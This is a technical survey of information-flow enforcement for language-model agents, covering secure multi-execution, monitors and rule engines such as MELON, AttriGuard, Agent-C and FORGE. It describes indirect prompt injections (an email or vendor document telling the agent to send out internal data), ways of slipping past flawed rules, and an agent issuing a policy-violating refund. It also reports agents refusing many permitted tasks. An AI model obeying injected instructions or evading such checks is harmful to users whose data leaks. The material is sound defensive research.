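A language model has no assignments or branches for a monitor to follow. Everything it has read sits in one context, and any later output may depend on any of it. After the assistant reads the salary file, a cautious monitor has to label all its later emails secret, which amounts to enforcing "no send after read". Two agent designs create finer labels by keeping data out of that context. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, in which one model turns the user's request into a program without seeing the retrieved data.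 A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts values such as addresses from that data. An interpreter runs the program, records each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks these records before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, which keeps the usual loop of model and tools but labels every message and tool result. FIDES can store a tool result in a variable that the planning model can pass to another tool without reading, so the label on the model's context doesn't change.

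## What changes when enforcement may run the program more than once?

Labels mark values that might have been different if a secret had been different. A mechanism that can run the program again on other inputs doesn't have to rely on this approximation. By running a second copy of the program, it can enforce noninterference without changing the behavior of programs that already satisfy it, provided that the programs are deterministic and their runs finish. This method works less well for language-model agents, because their outputs vary by chance and their tool calls have effects that should not happen twice.

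### One copy for each level

Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, proposed running one copy of a program for each security level. With two levels, the rules are:

- The public copy receives the real public inputs and a default value in place of every secret input.
- The secret copy receives all the real inputs.
- A public output takes effect only if it comes from the public copy, and a secret output only if it comes from the secret copy.

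Suppose the default salary is $0. The program *Leak* emails a colleague "4" if the salary is $50,000 and "3" otherwise. A harmless program, *Show*, emails "3" and then shows the owner the real salary. Emails are public outputs, and the display is a secret one.

| Program | Real salary | Public copy attempts | Secret copy attempts | What takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Leak* | $150,000 | email "3" | email "3" | email "3" |
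| *Leak* | $50,000 | email "3" | email "4" | email "3" |
| *Show* | $150,000 | email "3", show $0 | email "3", show $150,000 | email "3", show $150,000 |
| *Show* | $50,000 | email "3", show $0 | email "3", show $50,000 | email "3", show $50,000 |

*Leak* now sends the same email whatever the salary, while *Show* behaves exactly as it would without the mechanism.

The earlier impossibility proof doesn't apply, because it assumed that the monitor's output depends only on the trace it observes. When the salary is $50,000, *Leak* produces the same trace as *Four*, the program that always emails "4". But on the default salary, the public copy of *Four* emails "4" and the public copy of *Leak* emails "3".

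Devriese and Piessens proved two theorems about a small deterministic programming language. The soundness theorem covers every program, even one that leaks secrets when run normally. If two runs under enforcement have the same public inputs, they have produced the same public outputs after any number of steps, so not even the timing of an output reveals a secret. This holds because the public copy never receives a secret. The proof requires the public copy to finish before the secret copy starts, because otherwise the public copy might have to wait for the secret one, and the delay could leak information.

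The second theorem is that secure multi-execution is transparent. If a program satisfies noninterference and its ordinary run finishes, secure multi-execution produces the same outputs as that run on every channel. The public copy behaves like an ordinary run with default values for the secrets, which by noninterference has the same public outputs as the real run. The secret copy has all the real inputs, so its secret outputs also match.

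The theorem does not cover runs that never finish. If a program shows the owner a salary and then loops forever, the public copy never finishes, so the secret copy never starts and the owner sees nothing. The theorem also treats each channel separately, so someone who can watch several channels may see the outputs in a different order. *Secure Multi-Execution* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, 2013) refined the method for such observers.

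Inputs with side effects need another rule. If a program prompts the user with "Are you sure?", running two copies would show the prompt twice. Devriese and Piessens let only the public copy show the prompt, and the secret copy waits for the answer and reuses it.

Tests of the overhead used Google's V8 benchmarks in Mozilla's JavaScript engine, with two security levels on a dual-core computer. Running the two copies of a program one after the other at least doubled the time on these benchmarks but used little extra memory. Running them in parallel increased the time by only 2% to 25% and memory use by 50% to 100%. A test program that spent much of its time waiting for input and output ran faster than normal, because the two copies could wait at the same time.

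### Preventing a leak without detecting it

Secure multi-execution works without determining whether a program leaks. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), no method can detect noninterference violations exactly, either before or during a run, so methods that avoid false alarms silently change what programs do instead of detecting violations. All such methods known at the time ran the program more than once.

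Enforcement can also compare the copies and step in only when they disagree. Devriese and Piessens describe an earlier system, TightLip, which runs a second process with the confidential data removed and compares the system calls of the two. If the calls match, the original process continues unchanged. If they differ, TightLip can respond in several ways, including blocking the call or replacing the original process with the second one.

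For *Leak*, the two copies agree when the salary is $150,000 and disagree when it is $50,000. If the system blocks the email on disagreement, the colleague receives either "3" or nothing, and receiving nothing reveals the salary. If it sends the public copy's email instead, the colleague receives "3" in both cases. The comparison is safe only if outsiders receive what the public copy would have sent them whenever the copies disagree.

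If enforcement silently changes a program's behavior, the owner may not learn that anything was wrong. Devriese and Piessens suggest a warning when the copies' public outputs differ. The warning would have to go to someone allowed to know the secret.

### Which policies extra copies can enforce

Ngo and colleagues worked out how far this power extends beyond noninterference. They treat programs as black boxes, so the mechanism cannot read the code, but it can edit inputs and outputs and run extra copies on inputs of its choice. It must respond to each input before it takes the next, so it cannot hold actions back indefinitely as an edit automaton can. It must also treat alike any two programs with the same input-output behavior.

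An observation *M* is a finite set of pairs (*I*, *O*), where *O* is the program's output sequence on the finite input sequence *I*. For a policy *P*, let Bad(*P*) be the set of observations that no compliant program could produce. *P* is a safety hyperproperty, or hypersafety policy, if every violating program has some observation in Bad(*P*). A hypersafety policy is *testable* if an algorithm can decide whether any given observation is in Bad(*P*). Ngo and colleagues call this algorithm the reject test.

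For noninterference, let cl(*M*) be *M* together with all earlier stages of its runs. The reject test is

reject(M) ⇔ ∃(I, O), (I′, O′) ∈ cl(M): pub(I) = pub(I′) ∧ pub(O) ≠ pub(O′)

The earlier stages matter because a violation may not show in later ones. In one of the paper's examples, two runs have received the same single public input after two steps, but one has produced one public output and the other two. After the third step, their public inputs and outputs match again, but no compliant program could have produced the earlier mismatch.

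Ngo and colleagues class "no send after read" as 1-safety, so a single trace can refute it and the mechanism needs no extra copies of the program. Noninterference is 2-safety, so refuting it can take two traces, and infinitely many input sequences *I′* might conflict with the current sequence *I*. But the mechanism only has to try pub(*I*), which is *I* without the secret inputs, because the deletion test and the two-run test are equivalent for deterministic programs.

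Correcting a bad output is harder than finding one, because the corrections for different inputs must together satisfy the policy. Suppose a policy requires opposite outputs for inputs 0 and 1, and a program always outputs 0. On either input, a naive mechanism finds that the program outputs 0 on the other input too, so it changes the output to 1. The corrected program then always outputs 1, which still violates the policy. Ngo and colleagues avoid this by comparing each run with the *corrected* version of the other run and by fixing an order in which to make corrections. In this example, their mechanism would leave the output on input 0 unchanged and correct only the output on input 1.

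Ngo and colleagues proved that a black-box mechanism can exactly enforce every testable hypersafety policy that at least one program satisfies. The general construction is very slow because it may test every input sequence that comes before the current one in some list. For noninterference, one extra run per security level is enough, and if the mechanism stores the state of each copy instead of starting again, it comes close to secure multi-execution. Ngo and colleagues found no efficient choice of tests for the policy that a program must never reveal all *k* shares of a secret across its runs.

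They also proved that such a mechanism can enforce only hypersafety policies. If a program violates the policy, the mechanism must change its output on some finite input. By then it has observed only finitely many finite runs. It would make the same change to any other program with those runs, so no such program can be compliant. The runs are therefore an observation in Bad(*P*).

The second part of the upper bound requires some procedure to list all the *allowed* observations, which is weaker than requiring a reject test. For example, a policy might require every output to be the text of a program that eventually halts. A procedure can list the acceptable texts by running all candidates side by side, but it cannot decide in finite time whether to let a particular text through, so no black-box mechanism can enforce this policy. Ngo and colleagues suspected that every enforceable policy is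 testable but could not prove it. They also looked for a policy that, under the same conditions, program rewriting could enforce but their mechanisms could not, and found none.

### Detecting violations across collected runs

Even when enforcement cannot run extra copies of the program, a monitor can compare the traces of runs that happen anyway. This may detect a leak, but usually only after someone has seen the revealing output.

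*The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) gives an example from a conference management website that Bonakdarpour had used as an author. Two of his submissions were still marked as pending, but the presentation session column read "not yet assigned" for one and was blank for the other. Among papers with announced decisions, the column read "not yet assigned" for the accepted one and was blank for the rejected one, so he could infer both pending decisions by comparing rows that each looked harmless alone.

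The resources needed to check a growing log depend on how the monitor stores the traces. If traces share storage for their common beginnings, the log forms a tree. If they also share storage for their common endings, the log forms a more compact graph without cycles. For a fixed policy, the memory needed to check a tree grows only logarithmically with the size of the log, however often the policy's formula switches between "for all traces" and "there exists a trace".

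Storing the log as the compact graph saves space but can make the check much harder, depending on the formula. Noninterference for deterministic programs needs no switch and remains easy to check. The version for nondeterministic programs needs one switch, which makes the problem coNP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems. With unlimited switches, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

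*Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2024) considers a fixed number of parallel runs. Its monitors can check a requirement that another trace exists, because no later run could supply a missing one. Either one central monitor sees all the runs, or each run has its own monitor and the monitors exchange messages. For large classes of formulas, the paper shows how to build monitors that never give a wrong verdict and eventually report every violation.

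If new runs can keep arriving, the generators of Chalupa and colleagues can construct the traces that a monitor would otherwise wait for. The constructed traces need not be possible runs of the system. For example, a shared data structure is linearizable if simultaneous operations give the same results as they would one at a time in some legal order. The real system may never run them one at a time, but a generator can list the finitely many orders for the monitor to compare. In experiments, generators also helped detect violations faster for policies that contain only "for all".

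Secure multi-execution gets its second trace by running the program itself before the email goes out, so it doesn't need a generator, which would be hard to write for a language model.

### Running a language-model agent twice

Suppose the owner runs two copies of the office assistant, one with the real salary file and one with a blank file. If the assistant picks "3" or "4" at random, their outputs will differ half the time, and a mechanism that treated every difference as a leak would raise many false alarms. To avoid this, the mechanism could make both copies use the same random choices, or run each copy many times and compare how often each output occurs.

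Secure multi-execution doesn't compare outputs, so the public copy's emails still cannot depend on the salary. Devriese and Piessens saw no fundamental obstacle to letting each copy make its own random choices, but left the proof for later. Copies that choose separately may contradict each other, however. The public copy could email a colleague to suggest a meeting at 3, while the secret copy enters 4 in the owner's private calendar. Giving both copies the same random choices helps only partly, because a language model's probabilities can change with anything in its context.

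For this reason, work on agents often uses probabilistic noninterference. *PACE* (2026) defines a version that allows a small tolerance δ in how well an observer can tell the outputs apart. It uses this definition as a standard for comparison and does not claim that its defence meets it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a probabilistic guarantee for every program in a small language for writing agents, using labels rather than extra runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) presents a multi-agent version of CaMeL and acknowledges that this version would violate that guarantee, because untrusted data may decide which branch of a plan the agents follow.

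Tool calls cause a different difficulty. A call that books a room changes the world and also returns a result, so under the rules of Devriese and Piessens it counts as an input. The public copy would book the room, and the secret copy would reuse the confirmation. This assumes that both copies make the same request, as they do when the program is deterministic and noninterfering. Two copies of an agent may choose different rooms, leaving the secret copy with no suitable result to reuse. Letting it make its own booking would repeat the side effect and could reveal something about the secret to outsiders.

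Each additional level also requires another run of the model. Parallel runs save time, but the owner still pays for all of them.

### Masking the user's request

Two defences for agents also rerun the model, but to stop prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the attacker's text and hardly at all on the user's request.

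To see how MELON works, suppose the owner asks for a summary of the day's emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the salary file to an outsider.

1. The agent proposes its next tool calls as usual.
2. A second run receives the same retrieved data, but in place of the owner's request it gets a neutral prompt to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it.
3. MELON stores the tool calls that the second run proposes, without carrying them out.
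4. If a call in the original run closely resembles a stored one, MELON stops the agent before the call takes effect.

Here both runs propose to forward the file, so MELON stops the agent. A check for noninterference would instead raise an alarm when the runs disagree. Only the original run carries out calls, so side effects happen once. Zhu and colleagues set the models' sampling temperature to 0 to reduce randomness, and they check whether calls are similar instead of requiring an exact match.

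AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with 629 attack cases. In tests on it with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the success rate of the most effective of four attacks from 51% to about 1%. It also reduced the share of real tasks the agent completed, from 54% to 33% under that attack and from 80% to 68% without an attack. The second run roughly doubled the cost of model calls.

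All nine of MELON's false alarms with GPT-4o came from tasks in which the user had asked the agent to follow outside instructions, such as a to-do list on a website. MELON checks only tool calls, and of 66 attacks it missed across three models, 73% worked through the agent's text, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

Zhu and colleagues also give a bound on the error rate that falls exponentially with the number of reruns, each using a different neutral prompt. The bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the reruns' errors to be independent. Independence is doubtful when the same model reads the same malicious text each time. Using a hundred prompts would also require a hundred extra runs.

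MELON approximates a policy of integrity, not secrecy: untrusted data should not control the agent's actions. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives this policy a form close to noninterference. It keeps the trusted instruction fixed, changes the untrusted data, and checks whether a protected feature of the agent's action changes. MELON instead keeps the data fixed and changes the instruction, so it tests the policy only indirectly. If a false invoice gives the attacker's account number as a plain fact, the user's request to pay the invoice triggers a payment, but the neutral prompt may not. In that case the runs differ, so MELON allows the payment. It would also allow an email that reveals a salary if the user's own request led to it.

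He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, change the data instead. A shadow run keeps the user's request but receives a version of the tool results with the commands toned down. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. AttriGuard blocks a tool call unless the shadow run proposes an equivalent one. The shadow run starts each step from the original run's past actions so that small differences in planning don't accumulate. If the two runs call the same function with different arguments, another language model judges whether the difference matters.

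AttriGuard blocked all the fixed attacks in the tests, but it reduced task completion by about 3% and used about twice as many tokens. Attackers who knew the defence and could optimise against it succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 29.5% to 82% against the other defences in that test. The AttriGuard paper states that the defence is not provably robust.

Both systems resemble TightLip more than secure multi-execution, since the action that takes effect comes from the run with access to all the data. He and colleagues tried acting directly on the weakened data instead, which gave a worse balance between security and usefulness. The rewriting sometimes removed details that the agent needed.

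Even a perfect comparison would have to allow some influence. He and colleagues discuss the example of a user who asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page's language should determine who gets the email, even though the page is untrusted. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) makes the general objection that evidence of influence can make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

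### Copying the tools instead of the model

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) applies secure multi-execution to an agent's tools. These are usually ordinary programs, so running extra copies of them takes much less computation than running extra copies of a language model. The paper addresses tools from verified publishers that contain hidden malicious code. For example, a text-recognition tool keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call. When the agent later asks it to process an invoice, the tool adds the salary sheet to its request to an outside recognition service, which is allowed to see invoices but not salaries. A defence from Meta that restricts which addresses tools may contact allowed this leak in every trial, because the service's address was permitted.

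Germline execution starts each call from a process that has loaded the tool but has never held user data. Before the tool runs, the system groups the tool's declared destinations by what data each may receive. It makes one copy of the process for each group and gives that copy only the data its group may receive. If a call involves both the invoice and the salary sheet, the copy that contacts the recognition service receives only the invoice. The system discards the copies after the call, so they cannot carry anything over to the next one.

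The grouping must not depend on which addresses the tool actually contacts. Otherwise, a copy with the salary sheet could leak one bit per call by either contacting a service or not.

Aun and colleagues proved that what each destination receives depends only on data it may see, assuming that the copies cannot communicate, the starting process is free of user data and timing carries no information. They detected no forbidden disclosure in 153 attack runs against their defence, while the defences they compared it with, including a weakened version of their own, leaked data in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Most calls in their tests needed only one copy and took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

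The system does not copy the language model, which still reads whatever the tools return and decides what to send where. To control those decisions, Aun and colleagues label the returned values, and systems such as CaMeL and FIDES check the labels.

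## Why do rule engines for agent tool calls regulate the order of events?

Many rule engines for agents compare each proposed tool call with what has already happened in the run. They don't label the data the model works with or run anything twice. Developers often write the rules to stop data leaks, but the rules only restrict which calls may follow which. The engines work this way partly because of the limits on what a monitor can enforce and partly because of a decision to leave the agent's design unchanged.

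### What the engine can observe

A rule engine has to decide before a tool call takes effect, and it has only one run to go on. It usually can't postpone the decision either, because the agent is waiting for the call's result. An engine that only allows or blocks calls under these conditions can enforce at most a safety property. Each decision is a function

allow(h, c)

of the history *h* and the proposed call *c*.

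For the office assistant, the history lists tool names, arguments and results in order. After the assistant reads the salary file, the history includes the figure $150,000. If the assistant then proposes an email, the engine can read the email's text but cannot observe how the model produced it from its context. A search for "150,000" would catch a copied figure but miss "roughly a hundred and fifty grand", or a meeting time that the model chose because of the salary. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe an engine called ContrAgent that can match values in this way, and acknowledge that the engine doesn't track information the model has rewritten.

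To prevent every leak, whatever the model does, the engine must block every email after the model reads the salary. Even an email with harmless text could reveal something about the salary, because some model would send it for one salary and send nothing for another. The engine can detect that a read has happened and that the proposed call is an email, so it can enforce the rule "no send after read".

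Two parts of this argument are theorems. Execution monitors can enforce only safety properties, and they cannot enforce noninterference exactly from a single run. But neither theorem determines which safety property a developer should enforce. A rule about labels is also a safety property, and it can permit more than an ordering rule if the agent's design keeps secrets out of the model's context, as CaMeL and FIDES do. Microsoft recommends this approach for autonomous agents, starting by labeling every piece of data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. An engine could also run extra copies of the agent or its tools rather than rely on a single run.

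These alternatives require changes to the agent or more computation. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Guardrails* is a rule engine that runs between an application and its tool servers or model provider, without invasive changes to the application's code. ContrAgent's rules work with any model that uses the same tools. Designers therefore choose to regulate order largely because it is convenient, within the limits that the theorems set.

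### One call after another

An open-source engine documented by Interactive Inc. has perhaps the plainest rule of this kind:

```
flow("get_website").to("send_email").block()
```

The documentation defines the function as a ban on calling a given tool after another specified tool, although its name suggests that it tracks data. The developer can have it warn or keep a log instead of blocking. The check can also cover only the last *N* calls, in which case an agent could visit a website, make enough unrelated calls and then send an email without triggering it.

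Invariant Guardrails can test the arguments of a call too. A rule published by Invariant Labs is meant to stop personal data from reaching outside addresses:

```
raise "External email to unknown address" if:
    (call: ToolCall) -> (call2: ToolCall)
    call is tool:get_inbox
    call2 is tool:send_email({to: ".*@[^ourcompany.com$].*"})
```

The engine searches the trace for a call to the inbox tool followed by a call to the email tool with a matching address, and raises an error if it finds one. A similar rule in Invariant Labs' documentation triggers when the agent reads the inbox's contents and then calls the email tool. The documentation describes the arrow as matching the agent's data flow, but the rule has no condition relating the email's content to the inbox's.

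(The address test in the example is also wrong if the engine reads it as an ordinary regular expression. Square brackets match a single character, so the rule ignores every domain that begins with a letter found in "ourcompany.com". An email to someone at acme.com would go through.)

Developers can narrow such rules without changing their form. One version applies only if a detector finds a prompt injection in the inbox. Another, also from Invariant Labs, blocks a Slack message after the agent has read a Google document, but only if the message has link previews turned on.

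Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, express the same idea in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver derives the consequences of facts and rules. This is their central rule for workflows, slightly shortened and with the variables renamed:

```
compositional_risk(W, sensitive_externalization) :-
    before(W, First, Second),
    source_class(First, sensitive_read),
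    sink_class(Second, external_project_update),
    not composite_allows_flow(W, sensitive_external_transfer).
```

ToolGuardian treats a workflow as risky if a sensitive read comes before an update to an external project and no exception covers the pair. In the worked example, an agent queries a database and then updates a project on GitHub. ToolGuardian has vetted both tools, and the task permits each call by itself, but ToolGuardian blocks the workflow because of the order alone. It would do so even if the update contained nothing from the database. Its output is "allow" or "block", with a tag that identifies the reason.

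ToolGuardian needs facts about each tool, such as whether it reads sensitive data, which it collects beforehand from the tool's description, system calls, trial runs and source code. In a test with 12 single calls and eight workflows, it classified all 20 cases correctly. Ravindran and Deochake also tested a hand-coded version of the policy, which got all 20 right until they removed the rules about combinations of calls. It then let through four workflows it should have blocked. They caution that they designed the cases together with the rules, so the perfect score shows mainly that the program implements its specification.

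### From rule to formula to automaton

The Invariant rule about the inbox is easy to state in past-time temporal logic, which describes each moment of a run by what has already happened. Let *inbox* stand for a call to the inbox tool and *send* for an email to an address that the rule treats as unknown. **G** again means "at every step", and **P** means "at some earlier step". The rule becomes

**G** (send → ¬**P** inbox)

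The engine doesn't have to search the whole trace to check this formula. Let *b*ᵢ record whether **P** *inbox* is true at step *i*. It starts as false, and after each step the engine updates it:

bᵢ₊₁ = bᵢ ∨ inboxᵢ

This single bit is all the engine has to remember, so the automaton needs just two states.

| State | On *inbox* | On *send* | On any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| *unread* (b is false) | allow, go to *read* | allow, stay | allow, stay |
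| *read* (b is true) | allow, stay | block | allow, stay |

Apart from the names, this is the security automaton for "no send after read".

ContrAgent automates this kind of translation. Its users write temporal contracts, each with an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's own behavior. One of the example guarantees forbids changes to a customer's file after a check for money laundering:

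**G** (check → **G** ¬modify)

This version refers to events after the check, whereas **G** (modify → ¬**P** check) refers to events before the change, but both forbid the same runs. Each formula corresponds to a finite automaton. To save work, ContrAgent keeps the part of the formula that the run still has to satisfy and simplifies it after each event, rather than building the whole automaton in advance. The work needed for each check therefore doesn't grow with the length of the run.

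If a call would break a guarantee, ContrAgent can block it, redirect the agent to a safe alternative or refer the decision to a person. It removes a blocked call from its trace and tells the agent what it must do first, such as checking the refund policy before issuing a refund. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the engine or written procedures, the agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks and avoided 32% of the forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90% and 98%. With the procedures in the prompt instead, the agent avoided 94% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of the permitted ones, because it refused many of them.

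Translation can change a rule's meaning. One of ContrAgent's examples is that an agent must get fresh confirmation before sending anything if it has read untrusted content. The formula printed for it is

(¬send **U** confirm) ∨ **G** ¬send

where **U** means "until". The formula doesn't mention reading at all. It forbids a *send* with no earlier confirmation, even if the agent has read nothing untrusted, and it permits *confirm, read, send*, where the confirmation came too early. A formula closer to the description is

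**G** (read → ((¬send **U** confirm) ∨ **G** ¬send))

which requires a confirmation between each untrusted read and the next send. Two states are again enough, because the engine only has to remember whether a read is still waiting for a confirmation.

Rules with time limits or parameters need more memory. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that plans medical evacuations. It may launch a mission only if that mission received clearance and launch authority within a set period. One bit is no longer enough, because the engine has to store a time for each approval of each mission. The state must also advance once per tool call. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a single call may make several facts true at once, and that processing them as separate steps would silently distort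 the time limits.

ContrAgent also accepts requirements that blocking cannot enforce, such as sending a confirmation message at some point after every refund. A missing message counts as a violation only when the session ends, because the agent can still send the message until then. For open-ended duties like this one, ContrAgent can only remind the agent when the session is about to end and record a failure if the agent still doesn't act. Xiao and colleagues note that FORGE's policies, by contrast, can require a past condition but not a follow-up action.

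### Checking the contents of earlier calls

Order alone is too weak for some rules. A shop's assistant should look up an order only after identifying the customer, but it must also have identified the *right* customer. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built an engine called Agent-C for such rules. Here is one of them, leaving out a condition that the order must exist:

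```
before(
    get_order_details(order_id = o), True,
    login: find_user_id_by_email(email = .*),
    output(login) != "Error: user not found" &&
    state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(login)
)
```

The assistant can get the details of order *o* only if an earlier call found a user by email address and that user owns the order. (`True` means that the rule applies to every order.) The engine reads the owner from the shop's database when the assistant proposes the call, so it has information that is missing from the trace. Giving the engine this access is again a design choice.

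Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic:

∀t: details(t, o) ⇒ ∃t′ < t: login(t′) ∧ output(t′) = owner(o)

At each proposed call, the engine combines this formula with a description of the trace, including the new call, and passes both to Z3, a program that searches for a way to satisfy logical formulas. If Z3 finds a continuation of the trace that obeys the rules, the engine allows the call. Otherwise, the engine discards the call, treating it as a violation even when Z3 could not decide whether such a continuation exists.

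Agent-C can express rules about the future, such as the requirement that the agent close every file it opens. Opening a file passes this test, because a later call could close it. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C can mark the run as ending in an error but cannot make the agent close the file. During the run, it enforces only the safety part of the requirement.

Agent-C responds to a forbidden call by making the model try again. If it can read the model's probabilities for each next token, it goes back to the start of the tool call and generates a different one. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide these probabilities, so for those models Agent-C has to request a whole new response. After too many failures, it adds an error message to the model's context.

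Kamath and colleagues tested the engine on τ-bench, a benchmark in which another language model plays a customer. It has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, each with a written policy that the researchers encoded as rules. They ran the experiments three times. The table gives the share of runs that obeyed the policy and the share that also completed the task.

| Model | Tasks | Obeyed policy: without → with Agent-C | Obeyed and completed: without → with Agent-C |
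|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

For each domain, the researchers also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused the intended harm in 29.4% of the retail runs. In one case, it tried to send a refund to a PayPal account although its instructions required the original payment method or a gift card. With Agent-C, no model caused the intended harm in any run.

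The construction guarantees perfect compliance, provided that the encoded rules match the written policy. The completion figures are more informative, since an engine could achieve perfect compliance by blocking everything. Agent-C roughly doubled the number of compliant successes for Qwen3-32B. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks, it raised compliance by 30 percentage points but successes by only 1.5 points, so most of the runs it corrected still didn't solve the customer's problem.

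Two other safeguards were less reliable with Qwen3-32B on retail tasks. AgentSpec, another rule engine, achieved 84.1% compliance, and DynaGuard, which asks a language model to judge each call, achieved 77.1%. With the same model, though, AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C, 38.7% against 35.8%. Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

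### From "earlier" to "may have influenced"

Order in a log can be misleading when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent reads the salary file while another, which has had no contact with it, emails a customer. If the read happens to come first in the log, "no send after read" blocks the email. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* avoids this by replacing the single order with a happens-before relation, adapted from one that Lamport introduced for distributed systems in 1978. Event *u* happens before event *v* if a chain of these links leads from *u* to *v*:

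- the same agent, tool or user produced *u* and later produced *v*;
- *u* is a message that someone received before producing *v*;
- *u* is a tool call and *v* is its result, or *u* is a result that someone observed before producing *v*.

Neither of the two events in the office comes before the other in this sense, so a rule based on the relation would let the customer's email through.

FORGE, the paper's monitor, stores these links as a graph. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise an outside vendor's document, which contains a hidden instruction to send out internal data.

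| Event | What happens | Fact recorded |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | A system message configures the agent | |
| v₁ | The user asks for a summary of the vendor's document | |
| v₂ | The agent asks to read the document | |
| v₃ | The file system returns it, with the hidden instruction | untrusted input |
| v₄ | The agent asks to read an internal file | |
| v₅ | The file system returns the file's contents | sensitive input |
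| v₆ | The agent tries to email an outside address | external send |

Users write FORGE policies in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from a database with if-then rules. The policy for this example first spreads the "untrusted" mark along the graph:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Two matching rules define `HasSecret` for sensitive input. The last rule blocks an action that has both marks and sends something outside:

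```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The email v₆ depends on v₃, so it counts as tainted, and on v₅, so it also counts as carrying a secret. FORGE therefore derives `Deny(v6)` and blocks the email before it is sent. If the agent had read only the vendor's document, the email would have had only one of these marks and the policy would have allowed it.

In a small test of this policy with GPT-4.1-mini, FORGE stopped the attack in all five trials and let a harmless internal summary through each time. An agent that was only told not to leak data sent the secret in all five. If every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate, FORGE guarantees that a denied action never takes effect. It does not guarantee that the written policy prevents leaks.

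The graph shows only which events *may* have influenced an action. FORGE treats the model as a black box, so it records every message the model produces as dependent on all the messages in its history. If v₆ had been a faithful summary of the vendor's document with nothing from the internal file, the graph would have been the same and FORGE would still have blocked it. For a single agent that keeps its whole history, nearly every earlier event may have influenced the next call, so the policy amounts to an ordering rule that forbids any external send after both an untrusted and a sensitive read.

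Policies can recover some precision by examining each action separately. The FORGE paper compared two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results. One policy used FIDES's label rules, which forbid consequential calls once untrusted content is in the context. The other checked whether the user had asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. Under the label rules, the agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks and 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Under the second policy, the rates were 62.5% and 0.9%. With the repeated request but neither policy, they were 83.7% and 14.1%.

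Information flow depends instead on whether the email would have changed with the secret. For *Three*, which always emails "3", the graph has a path from the salary to the email, yet the email reveals nothing. The reverse can happen too, because the graph has no event for a message that nobody sent. Suppose the salary is either $50,000 or $150,000, and three agents follow these instructions:

1. Agent A reads the salary and messages agent B only if it is $150,000.
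2. Agent B waits a minute and messages agent C only if it has heard nothing from A.
3. Agent C waits two minutes, then emails a colleague "4" if it has heard from B and "3" if it hasn't.

If the salary is $150,000, A messages B, B stays silent and C sends "3". If the salary is $50,000, A stays silent, B messages C and C sends "4". No path leads from the salary file to the email in either run, so a policy that blocks only emails with such a path would allow both, and the colleague would learn the salary from the digit. This is the five-line version of *Leak* with silent agents in place of skipped assignments.

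## When does an ordering rule prevent the leak it stands for, and what else does it block?

The rule "no send after read" restricts only the order of two actions, but under the right conditions it prevents every leak of the salary file. Assistants that keep memories, browse the web or answer outsiders directly tend to break those conditions. Even when the conditions hold, the rule also blocks harmless emails, because after the first read it blocks every email for the rest of the session.

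### When the rule is enough

Suppose that

- the agent is deterministic, so the same history always leads to the same next action;
- secrets reach the agent only as results of reads that the monitor observes, and everything else the agent receives is public and independent of the secrets;
- outsiders see only the agent's sends, and the monitor checks every send.

Under a monitor for "no send after read", such an agent satisfies noninterference.

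To prove this, compare two runs, X and Y, with the same public data but different salaries. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be everything the agent has done and received before step *i* in each run, and let *k* be the step at which X attempts its first read. Then

xᵢ = yᵢ for every i ≤ k

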